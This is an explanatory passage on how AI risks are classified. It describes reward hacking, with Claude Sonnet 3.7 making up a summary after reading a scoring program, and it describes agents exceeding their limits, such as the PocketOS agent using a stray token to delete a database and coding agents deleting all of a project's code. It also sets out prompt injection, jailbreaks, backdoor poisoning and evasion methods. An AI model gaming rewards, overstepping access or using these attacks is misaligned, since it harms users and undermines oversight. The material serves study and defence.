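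This also settles a case that the original matrix left open. If all present-day AI is Type I, then so is the PocketOS agent, and its plan to use a stray access token must have an external cause, most likely a human mistake (Ic or Id). However, this makes "mistake" a very broad category. It covers a typing error in the code, a badly chosen goal and a harmful plan that the developers could not have foreseen, and each needs a different fix.

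The argument about instrumental convergence is weaker. It would hold for a program whose designers wrote each reasoning step. Developers of a trained model do not choose its abilities one by one, and some appear during training without anyone asking for them. Developers may still be responsible for releasing such a model, but saying they equipped it with those abilities is misleading.

Defenders may not need to settle whether a system has intentions. Ryder (2026), in *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models*, defines betrayal by function and reliability, not by mental states or moral intent, so a Type I system could betray people in this sense. The "artificial stupidity" school of thought, which the 2020 preprint of *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* contrasts with the Type I and II approach, also leaves intention aside. Its supporters classify systems by intelligence,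 regard any superintelligence as capable of a treacherous turn, and would limit an AI's memory and computing power to prevent one.

### Which type are language models?

Current language models, the systems behind chatbots, can at least express in writing everything the 2020 definition requires. A model asked about a deleted database can explain what it could have checked first and how things might then have gone. A chess program evaluates moves it could make but doesn't analyze why it lost, so it lacks part of what the definition requires.

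By 2021, Aliman and her co-authors had made the definition stricter, requiring a Type II system to be able to "consciously create and understand explanatory knowledge". In *Immoral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) list chatbots as Type I and state that large language models cannot create explanatory knowledge. They were writing about GPT-3 and similar models, which were much weaker than today's, and they did not test the claim. They also note that the two types are unrelated to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1 and System 2, which are two modes of human thinking.

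Researchers still disagree about what language models understand. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the view of Goddu and colleagues that current models have no genuine beliefs and no grounded grasp of meaning or truth. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) write that models increasingly function as agents that can pursue knowledge-related goals on their own. Both views could be right, since a model might search for an answer effectively without grasping what it means.

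The disagreement is partly about the difference between expressing a hypothesis and forming one. *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) distinguishes "instrumental" knowledge, which it grants to language models, from "worldly" knowledge, which depends on an internal representation of how things are, or world model. A model with only instrumental knowledge might produce a fluent "what if" sentence because it has learned how such sentences go, whereas a model with worldly knowledge could work out the answer from its representation of the situation.

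Several kinds of evidence would help to tell these apart:

- **Explaining unfamiliar cases.** *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?* (2024) proposes benchmarks for creating and evaluating explanatory hypotheses. Problems that do not resemble the training text would be the most informative, because a model could not pass by repeating a familiar explanation.
- **Looking inside the model.** Researchers could alter the model's internal representation of a situation and check whether its "what if" answers change to match.
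- **Predicting its own behaviour.** Researchers could ask a model what it would have done if one detail had been different, then run it with that detail changed. If it predicted itself better than another model with the same information could, it would seem to have some knowledge of itself.
- **Keeping up an explanation.** Aliman and Kester suggest an exercise in which a student and a language model each write the next paragraph of a research proposal, and an evaluator tries to pick out the student's chain of paragraphs. They meant it to train students, but it could also test models. A model that fooled the evaluator might be reasoning well, or the student might be writing badly.

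Passing all four tests would be strong evidence that a model has the abilities in the 2020 definition. It would not show that the model meets the later definition, because none of these tests can establish that a model does anything consciously. In 2020, Aliman and colleagues assumed that a system with the full set of abilities would be conscious. Whether current models are Type II therefore depends partly on which definition an analyst uses, and no available evidence could settle the question under the later one.

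Misclassifying a model could do harm either way. Aliman and her co-authors believe that Type II AI would deserve rights like those of humans and that enslaving it would be unethical. If people mistook a Type II model for Type I, they would deny it those rights and look for a human cause behind every harm it chose to do. If they made the opposite mistake, developers could blame a tool for their own errors. The 2020 paper leaves open whether the boundary is sharp, so a model might also fall in between.

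### The AI safety paradox

The two types lead to what Aliman and colleagues call the AI safety paradox: "AI control and value alignment represent conjugate requirements in AI ...". In quantum physics, "conjugate" describes pairs such as position and momentum, where the more precisely one is fixed, the less certain the other becomes. Aliman and colleagues use the word figuratively and do not propose a way to measure control or value alignment.

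They argue that people can control a Type I AI fairly easily, for example by giving it ethical goals, but that it does not understand enough to model human morality. A Type II AI could understand people and work out shared values with them. But it would also create new knowledge, and they follow the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that no society can predict its own future knowledge, so nobody could fully predict or control what the AI would do. They conclude that AI safety needs ways to correct errors as well as prevent them.

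One objection is that alignment itself makes behaviour more predictable. Nobody knows what a good surgeon will discover in the next ten years, but colleagues who know the surgeon's values can be fairly sure that the surgeon won't steal from patients. The online essay *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* starts from the thesis that people must be able to predict some of an AI system's behaviour to align its values. The essay is pessimistic about doing this for very intelligent systems. If the thesis is right, losing predictability would also make alignment harder, so there would be no trade-off between the two.

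Being able to predict what the surgeon will do is not the same as having control, since the surgeon might predictably refuse an order. The paradox therefore still holds as a claim about obedience, but in that form it is less worrying, because people often want an AI to refuse harmful orders.

*The AI Alignment Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, raises the concern that aligning a model better with one set of values may make it easier for someone to realign it with opposing ones. This is a different problem, despite the similar name.

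### Imagining how past failures could have been worse

In their 2021 paper, Aliman and colleagues reduced the scheme to four cells. They left out Type II risks, because no Type II AI existed, and dropped the environment column. The four cells are deliberate harm that arises before deployment (Ia) or after it (Ib), and unintentional harm that arises before deployment (Ic) or after it (Id). In one sentence of the preprint, they mistakenly call all present-day AI Type II while also stating that Type II AI does not exist. The published version corrects the label to Type I.

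The smaller scheme was designed for AI observatories, organisations that monitor AI and its effects to guide policy. Observatories were meant to record what had gone wrong and then ask how it could plausibly have gone worse. Psychologists call an imagined worse outcome a **downward counterfactual**. Risk analysts had already proposed using downward counterfactuals to study earthquakes and terrorist attacks.

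Researchers start with a collection of past cases, assign each one to a cell, and group similar cases within a cell into clusters. For each case, they then try to think of a plausible worse version within a time limit they set themselves. They rate the harm of that version from 1 (almost none) to 5 (a threat to human existence) and keep the case only if the rating is at least 4, meaning that someone could have died. Finally, they put the remaining cases back into their clusters and write a short scenario for each cluster.

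Aliman and colleagues began with 15 clusters and ended with eight:

| Cell | Cluster of past cases | Imagined worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | Defamation, harassment, revenge and sexual extortion | Suicide, or a killing provoked by faked evidence |
| Ia | Misinformation and disinformation | Deadly political violence |
| Ia | Non-consensual voyeurism using faked images | Suicide |
| Ia | Research on malicious AI | One machine tricks another's sensors and causes deaths |
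| Ia | Confusion about what is real, caused by the existence of deepfakes | Propagandists exploit the confusion to incite violence |
| Ib | Research on flaws in deployed AI | Attackers use undisclosed flaws to cause fatal road accidents |
| Ic | Social pressure that AI-driven social media amplify | People stop thinking critically, which makes incitement more effective |
| Id | Uses and conditions that designers did not anticipate | Medical AI becomes unreliable in a severe epidemic |

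Each scenario of deliberate harm is a small threat model, while each scenario of unintentional harm lists the designers' goals, the gaps in their knowledge and the unintended failures.

The last cluster includes face recognition systems that failed during the COVID-19 pandemic because so many people were wearing masks. These failures were unintentional and arose after deployment, so they belong in cell Id. Aliman and colleagues grouped them with other failures in unexpected conditions, including medical AI whose biases appeared only when it was used in a different place.

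The preprint sets out the worse version in full. In it, the designers want a high-performing AI, but their knowledge is incomplete because no training data can describe a hazard that has never occurred. A more aggressive unknown disease then appears, and doctors, who have come to rely on medical AI, have to act faster than they did with COVID-19. Some systems are still optimised for the world before the outbreak, while others have learned from new data that are too scarce and therefore biased. Their advice becomes unreliable, and the doctors have little time to check it.

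Based on this scenario, Aliman and colleagues recommend that hospitals and other critical services plan a human response team in advance, however well their AI is performing at the time. They also recommend releasing AI in phases, as regulators do with vaccines, and continuing to test it after release. An observatory that recorded only the mask failures might have recommended nothing more than training on pictures of masked faces.

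The method also depends heavily on who uses it. The face recognition and medical failures share a cause, data that predate the hazard, but other researchers might not have gone from one to the other. Aliman and colleagues acknowledge that people judge harm differently, and they chose a lethal threshold partly because it should be less controversial.

Researchers could still disagree about which clusters meet that threshold. Aliman and colleagues discarded all five of their ordinary clusters of design mistakes (Ic), including one on algorithmic bias that contained inaccurate AI-aided diagnosis. A patient could die after a wrong diagnosis, so another group might well have kept that cluster. The method also requires each scenario to be plausible but doesn't consider how likely it is. An observatory with a limited budget would have to estimate those likelihoods separately before deciding which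 of the eight to work on first.

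## How are deliberate attacks on AI systems classified?

Yampolskiy's matrix has only two cells, a and b, for everything that people do to an AI system on purpose. Security researchers divide attacks more finely, mostly by the three parts of a threat model, which are the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They sort goals by the property of the system the attacker wants to break, such as its availability. They sort capabilities by what the attacker can control, which might be the training data, the finished model or only the text that users type. Knowledge ranges from having a full copy of the model to seeing only what an ordinary customer sees. Most schemes also sort attacks by whether they happen while the system is learning from data or once people are using it.

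### An early scheme for systems that learn

Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed one of the first schemes for classifying deliberate attacks on AI systems in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). Spam filters and intrusion detectors had begun to learn from the traffic they processed, some of which came from the people they were meant to stop.

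Barreno and colleagues classified attacks by their influence on the system. A causative attack changes what the system learns by altering its training data, while an exploratory attack looks for weaknesses in the trained system without altering its training. They also distinguished targeted attacks, which aim at one or a few particular inputs, from indiscriminate attacks, for which any success is enough, but considered this a matter of degree. Finally, they classified attacks by the security property they violate. An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted as harmless, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless.

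With two options each, the three divisions give 2³ = 8 kinds of attack. For a spam filter, they might look like this:

| Influence and specificity | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Teach the filter to accept one particular scam | Teach the filter to block one company's mail |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Teach the filter to accept spam in general | Teach the filter to block so much real mail that people switch it off |
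| Exploratory, targeted | Reword one scam until it gets through | Forge a company's address on spam so that the filter blocks the company |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Look for any spam that gets through | Forge so many addresses that the filter blocks mail from everywhere |

The division by influence is the most useful one for a defender, because checking the training data can stop a causative attack but not a scammer who keeps rewording a message.

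The 2006 scheme uses "integrity" differently from the older security vocabulary, in which only unauthorised changes violate it. A scammer who rewords a message to get past a filter changes neither the filter nor its data, but the scheme counts this as an integrity attack because the filter gives the wrong answer. Later work on AI attacks has kept the newer meaning. The scheme also has no category for confidentiality, although an attacker who probes a system may be after the data it was trained on.

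### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the most detailed government scheme. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and has a separate index for them.

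Vassilev and colleagues first divide AI into two types. Predictive AI assigns inputs to classes or estimates numbers, as a spam filter or a face recognition system does. Generative AI produces new content, such as text. The main classes of attack are these:

| Attack class | What the attacker touches | When | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input to the finished model | In use | Integrity |
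| Poisoning | The training data or the model's parameters | In training | Availability, integrity or, in generative AI, privacy |
| Privacy attack | Nothing, since the attacker only sends queries and studies the answers | In use | Privacy |
| Supply-chain attack | Data or a model that the victim gets from someone else | Before the victim gets it | Whatever the planted flaw is meant to break |
| Direct prompt injection | The attacker's own prompt | In use | Availability, integrity, privacy or the safeguards against misuse |
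| Indirect prompt injection | A web page, document or other content that the model will read | In use | Availability, integrity or privacy |

**Evasion** is the attack researchers have studied most. In the standard version, the attacker starts with an input x and looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) = t, where f is the model and t is the wrong answer the attacker wants. The change must also be small, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for some limit ε. This limit is part of the threat model and reflects an assumption that people may also look at the input and must not notice anything odd.

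Attackers outside the laboratory often don't bother with small changes to an input. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping and blurring, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people, mostly to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. The figure does not show how many attempts succeeded. Federal prosecutors later accused a New Jersey man of passing the checks with fake driving licences and wigs.

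All of these attacks count as evasion, but a defence against one kind may be useless against another. For example, a model trained to ignore tiny changes in pixels may still fail to recognise a man in a wig.

In a **poisoning** attack, the attacker may insert or change training examples, or tamper with the model's parameters directly. Direct tampering suits federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model, because any participant can send a malicious update. Poisoning can worsen a model's performance in general or cause mistakes on a few chosen inputs. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker can supply examples but cannot choose their labels. For example, an attacker might post pictures online, knowing that a developer will collect and label them.

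Backdoor poisoning is harder to fit into the 2006 scheme. The attacker adds a pattern to some training examples, then shows the finished model the same pattern to trigger a mistake. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs. Barreno and colleagues would correctly call them causative, but a defender who went by that label alone might check the training data and forget to look for the pattern in live inputs.

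**Privacy attacks** differ in what the attacker wants to find out. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, which could show that a person had been a patient at a certain clinic. Reconstruction recovers the content of the records, and property inference reveals facts about the training data as a whole. Model extraction yields information about the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues note that traditional security taxonomies would call this group "confidentiality" attacks. "Privacy" is slightly misleading because model extraction can expose a company's trade secrets without exposing anyone's personal data.

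**Supply-chain attacks** overlap with poisoning. If a saboteur plants a backdoor in a free model and a bank downloads it, the attack is both. The supply-chain category is still useful because the bank did not train the model and cannot check the training data, so it has to inspect the model or find a supplier it trusts.

### What the attacker knows

For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A **white-box** attacker knows everything, including the training data and design. A **black-box** attacker knows little or nothing and can only send inputs and observe the outputs. A **gray-box** attacker is in between, and may know the design but not the parameters. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system would perform in the worst case, while black-box attacks are the most practical to carry out.

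These categories are not entirely fixed, because an attacker can learn more during an attack. Researchers who wanted to get past the email filter of the security company Proofpoint trained a substitute model and used what they learned from it against the real filter. Because they could see inside the substitute, they didn't need to see inside Proofpoint's model. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Keeping a model secret therefore gives a company some protection, but perhaps not much.

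A claim that a defence works is also hard to assess if it leaves out the threat model, which describes the attacker. Developers have often tested defences against weak attackers, and stronger ones have then broken them. One pair of researchers got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another group defeated 13 published defences by designing attacks specifically for them.

### Prompt injection

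Language models receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, so an attacker can disguise one as the other. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text where someone else's model will process it, and the user is usually the victim.

The generative AI half of the taxonomy also includes an attacker goal that the predictive half lacks. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a user may attack those safeguards to get help with something harmful. Vassilev and colleagues call this a misuse violation. Such an attack may eventually harm people who have no connection to the model.

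In their index, prompt injection appears under four of the five headings for generative AI: availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Evasion in predictive AI always violates integrity, so an investigator can infer from the name what the attacker compromised. "Prompt injection" describes only the method, so an incident report that uses the term should also state the attacker's goal.

The boundaries are also hard to apply. The networking company Cisco's own taxonomy used to separate prompt injection from jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Cisco explains in *Evolving With Agentic Risk* that it merged the two because the distinction was hard to apply, and it expects that five researchers would classify the hardest cases differently.

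NIST's distinction between direct and indirect injection is somewhat easier to apply, because it depends on who supplied the text, which an investigator can often find out. Some cases are still hard to classify. For example, a user might copy a paragraph from a website into a chatbot without noticing that it contains hidden instructions. The user entered the text, as in a direct injection, but a stranger wrote it and the user is the victim. "Indirect" seems the better label, since warning the user might help and banning them would not.

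The division into predictive and generative AI has a similar problem. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that people also use generative models for predictive tasks. If a company uses a language model as its spam filter, a spammer might add a sentence telling the model to mark the message as safe. The spammer would be using prompt injection to achieve evasion. The index has no entry for evasion under generative AI, so an analyst who counted evasion attacks from the index would miss this attack.

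### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue called ATLAS that breaks an attack into steps. It borrows its layout from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Each column is a **tactic**, something the attacker wants to achieve at that step, and lists the **techniques** for achieving it.

*What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security company Expel, describes how such an attack might go. The attacker reads about the target's AI systems (reconnaissance), prepares tools (resource development), gets a foothold (initial access) and reaches the model (AI model access). Later tactics include running malicious inputs (execution), keeping the foothold (persistence), taking data out (exfiltration) and, finally, doing damage (impact). An attacker can skip some tactics or return to earlier ones.

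Most of the tactics would be familiar to network defenders, but CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* identifies two that are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers the attacker's level of access to the model, from sending queries through a public interface to holding a copy of its parameters. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model, as the researchers did with Proofpoint's filter.

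ATLAS has grown quickly. In September 2025, it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (more specific versions of techniques), according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). By August 2026, Expel counted 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. EC-Council, a training and certification company, counts 57 case studies and 170 techniques, a total that appears to include the sub-techniques.

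This growth does not measure how fast attacks are increasing. MITRE has made it easier for outsiders to propose entries and now publishes updates every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Both changes would lengthen the list even if attackers did nothing new.

Many of the additions concern AI agents. MITRE developed a group of them with Zenity, an agent security company. They include planting false information in an agent's memory, collecting passwords from its settings and using its tools to send data out. These attacks don't apply to a spam filter, which has no memory of conversations and no tools.

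MITRE also labels each technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The higher levels cover techniques that testers have demonstrated on realistic systems or that attackers have used in real incidents. ATLAS thus includes some techniques shown only in research, although Expel describes it as built from documented incidents and security testing "rather than theory". A defender with little time could start with the techniques that real attackers have used.

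The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for limited coverage of agents, the AI system lifecycle, and the links between attacks and harmful content. Cisco was introducing a competing framework, so it had an interest in finding gaps. The criticism about agents was probably fairer in 2025 than it is now.

Listing an attack as a sequence of steps helps defenders look for steps that many attacks share, since blocking a shared step could stop all of them. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can carry out tasks without continuous human oversight. Its researchers matched the patterns they found to ATLAS techniques and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on.

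### One attack in both schemes

The attack on Amazon Q Developer, in which an intruder used a misconfigured token to slip malicious text into a release, shows how the two schemes differ. One reasonable classification is this:

| Part of the incident | NIST taxonomy | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder uses the token to get into the release | Outside the scheme | Initial access, through the supply chain |
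| The release carries malicious instructions | Indirect prompt injection on generative AI, in use | Execution, through prompt injection |
| The assistant would have deleted files and cloud resources | Availability violation | Impact |
| Someone had given the token too many permissions | Outside the scheme | No category for the cause, though the catalogue lists defences |

NIST's scheme doesn't include the token because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Their categories cover the malicious text well, but not how it got into the product.

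Security practitioners would normally call this a supply-chain attack. However, NIST's index lists only model poisoning under that heading, and the intruder did not alter the model. ATLAS avoids this problem because it allows several entries for one incident. It can cover both the supply-chain tampering that gave the intruder access and the prompt injection the intruder hoped to carry out next.

NIST's scheme describes the kind of attack better than ATLAS does. It specifies the property at stake and places the attack in the period when the model was in use, which means Amazon had no reason to retrain it. ATLAS puts the deletion under "impact", along with very different kinds of damage, so an analyst would have to read the individual technique to tell them apart.

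Neither scheme has an obvious place for what the intruder knew. Vassilev and colleagues discuss attackers' knowledge separately only for predictive AI, and ATLAS deals with access to the model, which the intruder did not need. But the assistant's source code was public, and reading it would have shown the intruder where to put the text.

Both schemes also describe the incident from the attacker's side. They have no category for the mistake in setting the token's permissions, which Landwehr and colleagues would have called an inadvertent flaw, or for the intruder's syntax error, which saved the customers' files.

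### Failures with no attacker

This focus on the attacker is deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues recognise that flaws in design and implementation can cause failures, such as inaccurate results, without any adversary, but they exclude those flaws from their scope. ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do. Neither covers an unaltered photograph that happens to fool a classifier, even if the mistake is exactly what an attacker would have wanted.

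The omission of the PocketOS deletion is more troubling. An analyst could match each of the agent's steps to an ATLAS tactic, from credential theft to impact, even though no adversary was involved.

US agencies have begun to define such cases separately. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance calls the systems it covers "super intelligence", or SI. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits or security measures their operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action.

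To apply this definition, an investigator has to know what the agent read. If an agent deletes a database after visiting a web page, the case could be an indirect prompt injection or a control incident. The deletion would look the same either way, so the investigator would have to check the page for planted instructions. That may be impossible if the page's owner has since changed it and the agent kept no copy.

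## How are accidents classified, and how do they differ from attacks?

Researchers at Microsoft and Harvard University put accidents and attacks on machine learning systems into one document. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues list 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones. NIST's taxonomy also covers most of the 11, including poisoning and model theft, but it leaves out these six:

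| Unintentional failure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A system trained by reward acts in unintended ways because the stated reward differs from what its designers wanted | A cleaning robot disables its own camera so that it finds no mess |
| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings as it pursues its goal | A robot knocks over a vase that stands in its way |
| Distributional shifts | The system cannot adapt to conditions that differ from those of its tests | An agent that avoids lava in a simulation walks into it after researchers move it slightly |
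| Natural adversarial examples | An unaltered input, found by searching for mistakes, fools the system | A classifier labels a dragonfly as a skunk |
| Common corruption | The system cannot handle ordinary distortions such as tilting, zooming or noise | Fog or a change in brightness makes an image classifier much less accurate |
| Incomplete testing | Developers do not test the system in the realistic conditions it has to work in | Nobody checks what a car does when the wind has knocked down a stop sign |

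Siva Kumar and colleagues combined the lists partly to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. Researchers had published more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning in two years, and these groups could not keep up. Developers and lawyers often mistook machine learning failures for familiar software attacks, such as data theft. The researchers also wanted engineers to use the list at work. Microsoft changed its development process so that engineers had a threat model to go through before releasing a machine learning system.

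Policymakers needed to see which failures existing law might not cover. In seven of the 11 attacks, the attacker breaks no traditional rule about access and uses the system much as a customer would, so a law against unauthorised access might not cover them.

The six accident categories overlap, and not all of them fit the paper's definition. Siva Kumar and colleagues define an unintentional failure as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This describes reward hacking, in which the system does earn the reward, but not a system that calls a dragonfly a skunk, because that output is incorrect. Incomplete testing is a mistake by developers that could lead to any of the other five. The paper lists the security property that each attack violates, but it gives the same entry, "safety of the system", for all six accidents. An engineer who looks up an accident therefore can't tell whether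 an attacker could cause the same failure.

### Accidents in 2016 and now

Reward hacking, side effects and distributional shift had already appeared together in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. They describe an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They sort accidents by where in the process things went wrong:

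- **The designer specified the wrong objective.** Side effects occur when the objective leaves out something that matters, and reward hacking occurs when the system can satisfy the objective without doing the job.
- **The right objective is too expensive to check often.** A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask everyone in the office about every object. Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of scalable oversight.
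- **The system behaves badly while learning or in new conditions.** A robot that experiments with mopping should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). What it learned in an office may also be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

Side effects are hard to prevent by subtracting points for every change the robot makes. If the penalty depends on how far the room is from its original state, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything too. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the room with how it would be if the robot had done nothing. That is better, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box.

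Language models from 2025 still hacked rewards. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models on eight kinds of task in which they could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one task, a model had to summarise several articles, but one article's file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. Every leading model in the study exploited such flaws at least some of the time in most of the tasks.

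Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward) for reasoning. The exploitation rate rose by 32 to 170 per cent. Some of this increase may reflect greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes got stuck before reaching the exploit.

The made-up summary could also count as a failure of oversight. A person who read every summary would have noticed it, but checking the format takes less work. The 2016 categories overlap here, but one points to a better scoring program as the repair and the other to more human checks.

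*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reran a set of small grid-based safety tests from 2017 on four language models. One test has a short path through a hazardous area and a supervisor who is only sometimes present. All four models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. Out of about 40 points on each score, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the score shown to it and 13.4 on a hidden score that counted safety.

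The models got these scores partly because the prompts did not explain the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps of a race track, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, out of about 45, so knowing the task helped a lot but did not fix the problem.

The models did badly when conditions changed. In the lava test, GPT-5-mini averaged −34 points and the best model −6.5, when about 40 was possible. The models nearly solved the safe exploration test, probably because a language model can often tell from the map what is dangerous without trying it.

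Side effects now damage people's files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 50 of them, the model did more than the user had asked. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code.

Vague requests can have similar effects. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) analyses 437 harmless instructions that led Claude 4.5 Haiku to do something unsafe. Of these, 41 were unclear requests to copy or synchronise files, which could lead the agent to wipe the destination first or move the files instead of copying them.

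### One weakness, two ways to find it

Natural adversarial examples show how close an accident can be to an attack. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that image classifiers mislabel. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 pictures from the nature website iNaturalist. They used software to discard most of these, including those that the classifier ResNet-50 labelled correctly, and chose 80 by hand from the remaining 1,452.

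Another classifier, DenseNet-121, was not used to select the 7,500 photographs, but it still got only about 2 per cent of them right. Ordinary classifiers usually score above 90 per cent on normal pictures of the same kinds of object. The results show that different models can share the same mistakes, but they are for classifiers from 2019 and are weak evidence about current ones.

The classifier's mistakes followed patterns. It labeled a black and white dragonfly a skunk, and snow in the background led it to predict a shovel. If a hiker uploads such a picture, the resulting error is an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an attacker could copy known errors like these without calculating any changes to the image. The hiker and the attacker might even upload the same photograph and trigger the same weakness in the classifier.

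Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe an even simpler method, the "test set attack". The attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs and hopes for a mistake. Users of Not Hotdog, an app that identifies hot dogs, fooled it with pictures of a granola bar and a traffic cone. Every model that sometimes fails on ordinary inputs is vulnerable to this attack, so a defence that makes such failures more common makes the attack easier.

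### Why chance seldom finds what an attacker finds

Random errors also show how close an attacker's target is. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts with a linear classifier, which separates right answers from wrong ones with a flat boundary.

To a computer, an image is a list of n numbers, so it is a point in a space with n dimensions. Let d be the distance from a correctly classified image to the boundary. Now add Gaussian noise, which changes every number by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the classifier makes a mistake when it exceeds d. The error rate μ is therefore

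μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If the classifier gets 1 per cent of noisy images wrong when σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.233 away.

The noise is much longer, with a typical length of σ√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so the length is about 0.1 × 388 = 38.8. Typical noise moves the image 167 times the distance to the nearest error, but causes an error only 1 time in 100.

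This happens because the noise spreads over 150,528 dimensions, with only about 0.1 in any one direction. To cause a mistake, it must move the image 0.233 in one particular direction, more than twice the usual amount. An attacker who knows that direction can put the whole change into it. A random change of the same size would typically move the image only about 0.0006 towards the boundary. Someone with a full copy of the model can calculate the direction, and others can estimate it from queries or a substitute model.

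Making random errors rarer protects a classifier much less against attackers than against noise. If the error rate under noise fell 10,000-fold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the distance to the nearest error would grow from 0.233 to 0.475, so an attacker would have to change the image only about twice as much. Gilmer and colleagues report that on one artificial dataset an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model failed on fewer than 1 in 100 million ordinary inputs.

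Real neural networks are not linear, so the formula is only a rough guide. Ford and colleagues tested several image classifiers at an error rate of 1 per cent and found that most images were close to the predicted line. In one example, the formula predicted the nearest error at a distance of 0.246. A search for one specific wrong answer found an error at 0.189, and a search for any wrong answer found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

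A related theorem holds for every classifier, linear or not. If a classifier makes a mistake on a share μ of the noisy versions of an image, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those noisy versions are within a distance of −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) from an error. With the figures above, that distance is again 0.233. No design can avoid this limit without reducing the rate of random errors.

### Three sensors and one trick

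Engineers often protect a system by adding backup parts. Suppose a machine injures someone only if three sensors all miss the person, and each sensor fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability (1/1,000)³, or once in a billion uses.

The chance that all three sensors fail is the chance that A fails, times the chance that B fails given that A has, times the chance that C fails given that both have. If the sensors fail independently, each of these chances is 1 in 1,000. If an attacker has a trick that reliably fools all three, the last two chances are close to 1, and so is the first whenever the attacker uses the trick. The chance of an injury is then roughly the chance that somebody tries it. Testing the sensors cannot measure that chance, because it depends on who wants to cause harm and how much effort they will make.

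Accidents can have a shared cause too. If thick fog blinded all three sensors once in 100,000 uses, joint failures would be about 10,000 times as common as the independent estimate. (The fog figure is invented.)

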